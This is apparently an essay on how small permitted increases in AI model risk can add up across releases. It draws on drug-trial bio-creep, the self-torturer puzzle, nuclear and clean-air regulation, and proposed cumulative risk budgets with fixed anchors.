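A small calculation shows how much this selection effect can matter. Suppose the first model answers 20 dangerous requests per 1,000. Each candidate to replace a model answers one more per 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate passes if its measured rate is no higher than its predecessor's, and the developer keeps training new candidates until one passes. If the true changes and the test errors both follow normal distributions, the average results per 1,000 requests are:

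| Standard deviation of test error | Candidates that pass | Measured change per release | True change per release | True rate after ten releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | −0.53 | −0.53 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 24% | −0.83 | +0.08 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 33% | −1.47 | +0.51 | 25.1 |

The rule steadily improves safety if the test is perfect. With the noisiest test, the measured changes add up to a fall in the rate from 20 to about 5 per 1,000, when it actually rose to 25. That test's error of 2 per 1,000 isn't unusually large, since a developer would get the same error from about 9,800 unpaired prompts per model.

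The rule in this example has a margin of zero but ignores the uncertainty in each estimate, which a non-inferiority test takes into account. With a margin of 1 per 1,000 and the noisiest test, only 7% of candidates would pass, and they would be worse than their predecessors by an average of 0.14 per 1,000.

Even a non-inferiority test can give the wrong result if something makes the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients in a drug trial switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. An inferior drug accepted this way may then become the standard for the next trial.

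Drift is also faster when several developers add risk at the same time. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of 10%. Krueger acknowledges that simple addition overstates the total, because the developers' risks overlap and may be correlated. The overlap makes little difference while the risks are small, since ten independent 1% chances combine to 9.6%. Correlation can matter far more, because the total is only 1% if all ten systems would fail for the same reason or not at all.

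Risk can also add up when developers compare their models with each other's. Suppose five companies take turns releasing a model, and each model gives an attacker a success rate 0.3 percentage points higher than the riskiest model already available. When the first company releases its second model, that model is 1.5 points above its first. It would fail a one-point limit measured against the company's own previous model, but it passes the same limit measured against competitors' models because it is only 0.3 points above the riskiest of them.

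Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic, in contrast to a sudden race to the bottom. Each company can reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, so nobody may notice the total. They add that a gradual increase is less likely to provoke an immediate public backlash that might help stop it.

Growth in use can raise total harm much more than the permitted increases in risk do. If the rate of harm per use rises by 10% and use rises by 50% with each release, total harm after ten releases is about 150 times as high. The higher rate multiplies harm by about 2.6, and the extra use multiplies it by about 58. A rule that limits only the rate per use would not limit the harm added by extra use.

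Finally, some baselines can only move up. Suppose each new model is equally likely to be one point riskier or one point safer than its baseline. If the baseline is always the latest model, it stays the same on average. If it is the riskiest model available, safer releases don't lower it, so it rises by an average of half a point per release, or five points in ten releases. Withdrawing the riskiest model could lower the baseline, but a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects in particular to judging each open-weight release against the previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope" and "bad risk management policy".

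### Bio-creep in chains of drug trials

Medical statisticians call this kind of drift "bio-creep". Each new drug is slightly worse than the one before, until one that doesn't work at all passes a trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) noted in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* that people had mostly discussed it as a theoretical possibility, and ran simulations to find out when it would happen.

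Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated 1,000 chains of 11 trials for each set of conditions. The first trial in each chain compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo suffered the harmful event, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. The other ten were non-inferiority trials, in which a new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard drug's effect to be approved. In the main simulations, an approved drug became the new standard if its estimated effect was the highest so far. The researchers counted a drug as ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.1 times the drug's rate, and as harmful if patients did worse on it than on a placebo.

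The next table gives the results for one group of drugs, with each trial stopping after 100 events. From the third row on, each row includes the problems of the row above and adds another.

| Conditions | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays the same in every trial | 0.6% | 0% |
| The share of patients who respond to the drugs falls steadily | 1.9% | 0.2% |
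| New drugs are also, on average, a little weaker than the current standard | 19.2% | 9.9% |
| Analysts also ignore the uncertainty about the standard's effect | 35.2% | 21.6% |

Bio-creep was rare when drug effects stayed constant. Even among the weakest group of new drugs, at most 6% of chains approved an ineffective one. When fewer and fewer patients responded, the figure reached 16.3%, and larger trials with five times as many events only reduced it to 10.2%.

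AI models probably resemble the third row more than the first. Developers usually build a new model on the methods and data of the last one, so if safety slips, the next model starts from the lower level. Refusal training also becomes less effective as attackers find better attacks, much like the falling response to treatment. Suppose a reference model answered 2% of dangerous requests when a regulator accepted it, but answers 6% once attackers have new jailbreaks. A new model that answers 7% is only one point above the reference model's current rate, but five points above the rate the regulator accepted.

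The standard could also drift more easily under an AI rule than in these trials, because the rule might let any accepted model become the next reference. In the main simulations, the standard changed only when a new drug appeared to be better. However, the trials required a new drug to keep only half of the standard's effect, which is very lenient, and a tighter margin would slow the drift.

The more the first trial overestimated its drug's benefit, the easier it was for weak drugs to pass later. In the chains that eventually approved an ineffective drug, the first trial had estimated the placebo rate at about 1.9 times the drug's rate. In the other chains, the estimate averaged about 1.7, still above the true value of 1.5.

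Everson-Stewart and Emerson tried comparing a useless drug with whichever approved drug gave it the best chance of approval, and the results hardly changed. A weak comparator is easier to match, but companies could not tell which approved drugs were truly weak and which had merely done badly in a trial. An AI developer may know much more about its own older models, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

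Evidence from real trials is less reassuring. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that these margins do not prevent a loss of effect on average. It notes that companies may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. *A victim of its own progress* considers bio-creep more than a theoretical danger in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs now compete.

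### The puzzle of the self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the general problem in 1990, in an essay reprinted as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring ones. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. Each week the money seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0.

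A comparative rule with a margin puts a regulator in a position similar to the self-torturer's. But the self-torturer is paid for pain he suffers himself, while an AI developer earns much of the benefit and other people bear much of the risk, so the developer has even less reason to stop.

Some replies deny that the steps are harmless. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue in *Self torture and group beneficence* that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong, and later philosophers have set out their answer in detail. If the man tried the settings many times in different orders and described each one, he might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, or the last would feel the same as the first. For a rule-maker, this means that a difference too small for one test to detect still counts, and that enough tests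 can reveal it.

Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* traces the mistake to a common shortcut. When two options are nearly equal in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide on the others. The self-torturer treats the pain at neighbouring settings as equal and looks only at the money. The psychologist Amos Tversky used sequences of such options to get people to prefer each option to the next but the last to the first. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere. A safety margin builds the same shortcut into a rule, because it treats risks within δ as equal, so the choice between them rests on commercial considerations.

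The blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) gives a simpler reply. If 100 steps together are not worth the money, then the average step isn't either, so at least one of the weekly decisions must have been wrong. Suppose each model release brings benefits worth 10, and total harm after k releases is k². The first five releases add harms of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so each is worthwhile. The sixth adds 11, so it is not worthwhile. After ten releases, the total harm of 100 cancels the total benefit of 100.

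This reply also shows when accumulation is acceptable. If each release added a harm of 4 instead, ten releases would bring benefits of 100 for a harm of 40, and there would be no reason to stop. A rule-maker can approve a long series of increases if it properly weighs each one at the level of risk already reached, but approving an increase merely because it is small is a mistake.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that any single step has to be wrong. Avoiding a life of pain is a vague goal, like writing a good book, and no particular step decides whether a person achieves it. They think the self-torturer may accept any one offer on its own, but must stop somewhere if he faces the whole series. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets every earlier step and doesn't expect another. His choice seems reasonable each week,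 but he ends up in the same agony. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor chooses to ignore the earlier steps, and can allow a large total increase in risk through decisions that each seem reasonable.

Their example of smoking is closer to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The hundredth is no more dangerous than the first, but the smoker's total risk keeps growing. Similarly, if every release of a new model carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 100 releases would carry about a 9.5% chance of at least one. Even a margin of zero, which permits no increase in risk from one model to the next, would allow all 100 releases, because each carries the same risk.

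In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument cannot succeed if vague goals merely produce the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* discusses another of Elson's objections, that some step in the series must cross the line even if nobody can identify which. A regulator does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view it should not wait for a release that obviously crosses the line.

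Quinn thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who never makes a plan and goes to 1,000. White argues that people should act on the plan it would have been reasonable to make at the outset, whether or not they made it. By that reasoning, a regulator that never set a limit on total risk cannot defend the fortieth small increase by saying that no limit forbids it. It should ask what limit would have been sensible before the first release.

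### When the drift is towards safety

The same mechanism can reduce risk. If the margin is zero and the tests are accurate, each release is at least as safe as the last, and every improvement becomes the new minimum. If each model must be 5% safer than its predecessor, ten releases reduce a 2% rate to 1.2%. The French railway rule works somewhat like this.

Statistical caution can make a zero margin even stricter. A model that is exactly as safe as the one it is compared with has only a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with no margin, so a model must be measurably safer to pass. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also found that when the quality of new drugs varied widely, some were much better than the first drug, and the approved drugs became more beneficial over time.

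Real products don't always use the allowance a rule gives them. The generic drugs that Davit and colleagues reviewed matched the originals on average. Among AI models, Gemma 4 resisted Mitra's attacks better than the two generations before it, though the difference may be due to chance.

However, requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last has drawbacks. A developer can lower the rate of harmful answers by making a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and a model that refused everything would pass every such comparison. Improvements also become harder to prove as the rate falls, because the tests need more prompts. A strict rule against any increase can also block a model whose risk is very low, as it would have blocked Claude Mythos Preview.

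### How to tell which way a series has moved

The most useful evidence is a direct comparison of the newest model with the first. Suppose risk rises by 0.3 points with each release, and any comparison of two models has a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Comparison | Expected result | Typical 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model with its predecessor | 0.3 points | −0.5 to 1.1 |
| Sum of ten separate comparisons | 3 points | 0.4 to 5.6 |
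| Newest model with the first, after ten releases | 3 points | 2.2 to 3.8 |

No single step looks significant, but the direct comparison clearly shows the accumulated increase in risk. It also avoids adding up ten separate errors, each of which may have helped a model pass.

To compare a new model with an older one, a developer needs the older model's weights and safeguards in working order. It should test both models with the best current attacks, on tasks hard enough to reveal differences between them, and with prompts it did not use when deciding to accept either model. It should also report the older model's original score, so that readers can see whether that model has become less safe as attacks have improved. Records of rejected candidates would show how much choosing among candidates could have distorted the accepted models' results.

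Tests alone can't show whether total harm has risen. Answering that also requires data, for every major developer, on the number of users, the kinds of work they give each model, and the incidents that follow. Some risks will remain a matter of judgement, and the public information about those is coarse. For example, Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk show the direction of some changes, but an outsider cannot tell how many increases could occur before the rating rises above "very low".

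## Fixed reference points and limits on cumulative risk

The simplest way to stop a chain of models from drifting is to compare every one of them with the same old model, a fixed anchor. If R(0) is the anchor's risk and B is the largest total increase the rule allows, every release k must satisfy

R(k) ≤ R(0) + B

The limit stays the same however many releases there are, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a large increase into small ones.

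Over time, though, new models resemble the anchor less, so shared errors cancel less well. A compromise is to compare each model with the last one that went through a full assessment. That reference is more recent, but it changes with each full assessment. Suppose the first model answers 2% of dangerous requests. The table shows the highest rate that each of four rules permits after 20 releases.

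| Rule | Highest rate after 20 releases |
|---|---|
| At most 1 point above the predecessor | 22% |
| At most 3 points above the last fully assessed model, with a full assessment every fifth release | 14% |
| At most 1 point above the predecessor, and never above 10% | 10% |
| At most 3 points above the first model | 5% |

The second rule still allows drift because the full assessment in this example is only another comparison. The drift would stop if the full assessment also applied a limit that did not depend on earlier models.

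Rule-makers may also want to retire old references, so that a developer in 2030 can't justify a risky model by pointing to a riskier one from 2025. But if they replace the anchor with a newer, riskier model and start counting again from zero, the increase so far no longer counts toward the limit. They can avoid this by subtracting that increase from the total allowance. If the allowance is 10 units of risk and the new anchor is 7 units above the old one, 3 units remain.

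A cumulative risk budget caps the sum of the changes instead. With perfect measurements, that sum equals R(k) − R(0), so the budget and the fixed anchor are the same rule. In practice they differ because errors in the separate comparisons add up. The rule-maker must also decide whether reductions in risk can offset increases. If risk rises by 3, falls by 3 and rises by 3 again, the net change is 3 but the increases add up to 6. Counting the net change rewards safety improvements, but it also lets a developer use a doubtful improvement to offset a real increase.

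These measures don't help if the anchor was too dangerous to begin with. Only an absolute ceiling on R(k) addresses this, but checking a model against it requires the absolute risk estimate that comparison was supposed to avoid. A rough estimate may be enough if the risk is far below the ceiling.

### Small changes at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits both the size of each increase in risk and the total. Since 1998, its Regulatory Guide 1.174 has covered changes to a plant's licence that may slightly raise risk, such as testing some valves less often. The third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), measures risk mainly by core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

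| Increase in core damage frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million ("very small") | Considers it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases of radioactive material. A change should satisfy both sets.

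Suppose a plant's total is 6 in 100,000 and its owner makes a series of changes that each add 0.9 in 100,000. After five changes, the total is 10.5 in 100,000, which is above the limit, so the NRC would not consider another increase of that size.

Very small changes could escape this limit, because the owner need not calculate the total risk for them. Fifty changes of 0.9 in a million would add 4.5 in 100,000. The guide therefore asks owners to track the combined effect of past changes and to report any that their risk model does not yet include. If there are signs that the total risk is well above 1 in 10,000, the owner should look for ways to reduce it. But the guide does not cap the sum of very small changes, so the NRC has to notice the trend and act.

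Plant owners may bundle changes so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another, but the NRC restricts these trade-offs, much as French engineers do for trams. The owner should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The bundle also should not create significant new ways for an accident to happen.

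The NRC describes the lines between its categories as "intentionally blurry", because risk models are too approximate for decisions to rest on a number alone. It is stricter where owners approve changes themselves. If the calculated risk exceeds the guidelines, these owners may not treat them as met and must ask the NRC for approval to go ahead. AI companies mostly approve their own releases, so they also need firm limits.

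The NRC chose to permit only small increases in risk, though it could in theory have let plants drop every precaution not needed for "adequate protection", the legal minimum. It did so because of the uncertainties, and because new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to frontier AI.

### The Clean Air Act's increments

The nuclear guide covers one plant at a time, whereas the Clean Air Act limits the combined effect of many polluters in areas where the air is still fairly clean. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* (2013) sets an allowance, called an increment, for how far pollution may rise above a baseline. For the annual average of sulphur dioxide, the increment is 2 micrograms per cubic metre in class I areas, which include large national parks, 20 in class II areas and 40 in class III areas. Pollution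 also may not exceed the national air quality standard, even if some of the increment remains.

Suppose the baseline in a class II area is 15, the allowed increase is 20, and three proposed factories, applying in turn, would each add 8. The first two bring the increase to 16. The third would bring it to 24, so it can't get a permit unless it cuts its contribution to 4. If regulators measured each factory's increase only from the pollution level just before it opened, all three would pass. If the national standard limited total pollution to 30, the second factory would also have to cut its contribution, to 7.

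A factory must also use the best available pollution controls, taking cost into account, even if plenty of the increment is left. This makes the increment last longer. An AI rule could likewise require good safeguards from every developer, even when part of the risk budget is unused.

The baseline is hard to fix. According to the definitions in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, it is the level of pollution when someone first applies for a permit in the area. Different areas therefore have different baseline dates, and the legal scholar Stensvaag (2011) examines the "random, chaotic" way these dates arise. However, sulphur dioxide and particulates from any major facility begun after 6 January 1975 count against the increment, regardless of when the first application arrives. Congress passed the provision in 1977, so companies could not avoid it by rushing to build. An AI regulator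 that announced a future anchor date would give developers a reason to release risky models before then.

The count also covers more than new factories. Federal regulations in the eCFR require a state that loosens its pollution plan to show that the extra pollution will not push the total above the increment. For AI, the equivalent would be to deduct from a developer's risk budget when it weakens the safeguards on an existing model. But with federal approval, governors can exclude some pollution from the count, including temporary emissions from construction. Each exclusion makes the official total a less accurate measure of the pollution people breathe.

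### Anthropic's triggers for a full assessment

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy used the last comprehensively assessed model as the reference for deciding when to do another comprehensive assessment. According to *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a LessWrong discussion, Anthropic would do one if six months had passed or effective compute had risen more than fourfold since the last. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The six-month limit was useful because fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model with little extra compute.

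The fourfold rule applied to cumulative growth. If effective compute rises by 50% with each release, the third release is at 3.4 times the starting level and the fourth at 5.1 times, so the fourth triggers an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, these increases would never have triggered one.

One participant in the discussion objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. Another replied that the policy already required an assessment at least every six months.

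A full assessment under the old policy required Anthropic to check the model against its capability thresholds as well as compare it with an earlier model. Because those thresholds did not move with each release, a series of small improvements would eventually reach one.

Anthropic's current policy replaces the compute trigger with regular Risk Reports and a judgement about capability. The reports are on a similar schedule to the EU code's six-monthly updates. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of any new public model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

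Each published analysis raises the threshold for requiring the next one, so a series of modest improvements might never require an analysis between reports. The next Risk Report would still cover the public models, but a company releasing a model every ten weeks could have released two or three by then. "Significantly" is also much vaguer than a fourfold rise in effective compute, although outsiders could not easily have calculated that either.

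Two of Anthropic's thresholds use fixed reference points. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, it compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If it instead compared each year with the year before, a doubling spread over four years would look like a rise of only 19% a year.

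The policy does not cap the total increase in risk between reports. But each report must describe how Anthropic's safeguards have changed and how those changes affect overall risk, so the reports could provide some of the information needed for a risk budget.

### Proposals for AI risk budgets

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) has developers divide their total risk tolerance among different capabilities. A company that focuses on programming might allot more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. This approach is useful because it connects test scores and safeguards to an amount of harm, but the connection in the example relies on expert judgement and risk models that are still immature.

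*CENTRY* (2026) divides the risk budget for one AI system among its data, hardware and models, and updates the estimates continually. It points out that a system can stay within its total even when one part exceeds its share, because another part uses less than its own. Averaging test results can likewise let good results offset a bad one, so each kind of risk needs its own limit.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, looks at the whole industry and borrows from bank regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators started to watch for dangers building up across many banks at once. Mehta proposes that a government coordinator do the same for the models AI companies use internally, with a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

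ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R each range from 0 to 1. If the total for the leading companies grows unusually fast, the coordinator can require more testing or slower deployment.

Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous model so far and reach relative to the most widely used one. This makes ECAR a poor unit for a cumulative budget, because if every model becomes twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores stay the same. The trigger also responds to the rate of growth, so the coordinator could relax the requirements when growth is slow, even if the total is still rising. Mehta argues that rules that loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. That may be true, but the industry would still need a separate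 limit on the total.

### A worked budget for five releases

Here is an invented budget for one company and one kind of risk, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Anchor | Release 0, fully assessed at 40 and kept in working order |
| Unit | Expected damage from cyberattacks with the company's models, beyond what attackers would do without AI |
| Limit per step | 5 above the predecessor |
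| Total budget | 10 above the anchor |
| Ceiling | 55 |
| Ledger | Each increase goes in at the upper end of its 90% interval, until a full assessment replaces the running total |
| Full assessment | When entries since the last one exceed 6, after six months, or when a model has a major new ability |

The unit measures total damage over a year, so it rises if more people use a model or if the model becomes more dangerous. The company's figure is relative to a world without AI, so a rival's careless release does not lower it.

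Recording the upper end of the uncertainty interval as the increase in risk gives the company a reason to test well. A quick test has an error of 2 either way, so an estimated increase of 1 counts as 3. A full assessment compares the new model directly with both the anchor and the model it replaces. Its error is 1 either way, so the same estimate counts as 2.

| Release | Estimated increase | Entry | Outcome | Ledger total |
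|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Accepted | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Entries reach 7, so a full assessment follows and finds 3 above the anchor; accepted | 4 |
| 3 | 4, then 1 with better safeguards | 6, then 3 | Fails the step limit, then passes on new test tasks | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | New hacking ability, so a full assessment follows and finds 7 above the anchor; accepted | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | Passes the step limit, but a full assessment finds 10 above the anchor; accepted after better safeguards bring this down to 7 | 8 |

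At release 2, the full assessment reduces the ledger total from 7 to 4 because it replaces two cautious entries with one better measurement. At release 4, the quick test misses some of the danger. The earlier estimates add up to 6 above the anchor (3 + 1 + 2), but the full assessment gives 7 because it also covers the new ability. The true step is therefore about 3, still within the limit of 5.

The budget matters most for release 5, which is 10 above the anchor, or 11 at the upper end of the interval. The upper end exceeds the budget of 10, so the company has to improve its safeguards, delay the release or ask the regulator for a larger budget. A limit on single steps would have allowed the release, because it is only 3 above its predecessor. Under that limit alone, five releases could have raised the damage by as much as 25.

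Now suppose attackers discover new jailbreaks that raise the anchor's expected damage from 40 to 48. If the jailbreaks raise release 5's expected damage by the same amount, the difference between the two is still 7 and the ledger does not change. But release 5's expected damage could now be as high as 56, which is above the ceiling, so the company must act even though it has released nothing new.

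### The need for a common unit

The example budget assumes that assessors can estimate expected damage to within $1 million or $2 million a year, which nobody can do for frontier AI. A budget also seems to require a way of comparing very different harms. Ziosi and colleagues list economic losses, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights, and note that these may have no common measure. They found that companies' frameworks often omit or only imply how to combine risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that numerical limits can encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates.

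*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the basic measure for misuse and builds models that separate the harm people would do without AI from the harm that AI adds. It uses a different approach for the automation of AI research, so it does not measure every risk in the same unit.

A cumulative risk budget can use a different unit for each hazard. The Clean Air Act has separate increments for sulphur dioxide and particulates, and a factory can't make up for exceeding one by emitting less of the other. An AI regulator could likewise keep separate budgets for hacking and biological weapons. Each measure would only have to stay consistent over time and rise with the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses core damage frequency as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer, and a biological weapons budget could use the share of novices who complete a fixed set of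 harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help.

This answers only part of the objection, because laboratory skill, like benchmark scores, has no known link to the number of successful attacks. A running total measured in laboratory skill can show how far risk has moved from the fixed reference point, but not how far it can safely move. Until there is better evidence, the most sensible response to reaching the cumulative risk limit is to stop the developer from approving its own release and require a full assessment by someone else. This fits the advice in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

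### Anchors that go stale

A model from 2026 may be a useless reference point in 2031 because it might fail every task that makes the newer models dangerous. Old safeguards may also stop working on new hardware, and people may start using models for work that nobody had tried when the regulator chose the reference point.

A regulator can replace the anchor before it becomes useless. Assessors measure the gap between the old and new anchors while both still give informative results on the same tests, then count that gap toward the limit on cumulative risk. Each replacement adds some measurement error, so replacing the anchor every few years is better than replacing it at every release. Abilities that the old anchor lacked still need an absolute assessment.

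A budget that made sense when AI wrote advertisements may also become too strict once AI is curing diseases, and it would be unreasonable to hold developers to it forever. The Clean Air Act provides a public process for enlarging an increment. A state can move many areas into class III, but only after publishing an analysis of the health, environmental and economic effects and holding a public hearing. The governor must approve, and so must local governments representing most of the residents. Large national parks can't move to class III, and the national ceiling still applies everywhere. An AI regulator could likewise raise a budget after weighing the benefits in public, rather than letting it grow because nobody compared the latest model with the first.

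### Who adds up the risk across developers

If five companies each have a risk budget of 10 units, their combined risk can rise by 50, and every new company adds another 10. A shared budget would prevent this, but nobody tracks the companies' combined risk. A shared budget could also be unfair, because the first companies to release models can use it up and leave nothing for a later, more careful company.

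Mehta would give the ledger to a government coordinator, but acknowledges the difficulties. A bank's assets and liabilities have to balance, whereas for AI capability there is "no accounting identity to audit". Banks also spent decades building reporting systems before regulators could measure how one bank's failure might spread to others. A government with detailed knowledge of every company's models might also abuse that knowledge, for example to pressure companies it dislikes. Mehta suggests limiting by law how the coordinator can use the data, and making its powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

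Companies might also understate their own entries. Banks did something similar by choosing favourable assumptions for their risk models, and international rules now require a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes that AI companies report both their own figure and a standard one, so that outsiders can see the gap. This would make favourable assumptions much easier to spot, though it wouldn't reveal an error common to both methods.

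A shared ledger could start with the Model Reports that the EU's AI Office already receives from most of the leading American developers. If the Office asked them all to report one or two risks in the same unit, it could add up the entries without waiting for a worldwide regulator. The total would leave out companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, and would count an attack twice if the attacker used two companies' models. Even so, the Office could see whether the total was rising quickly while each company reported only small increases.
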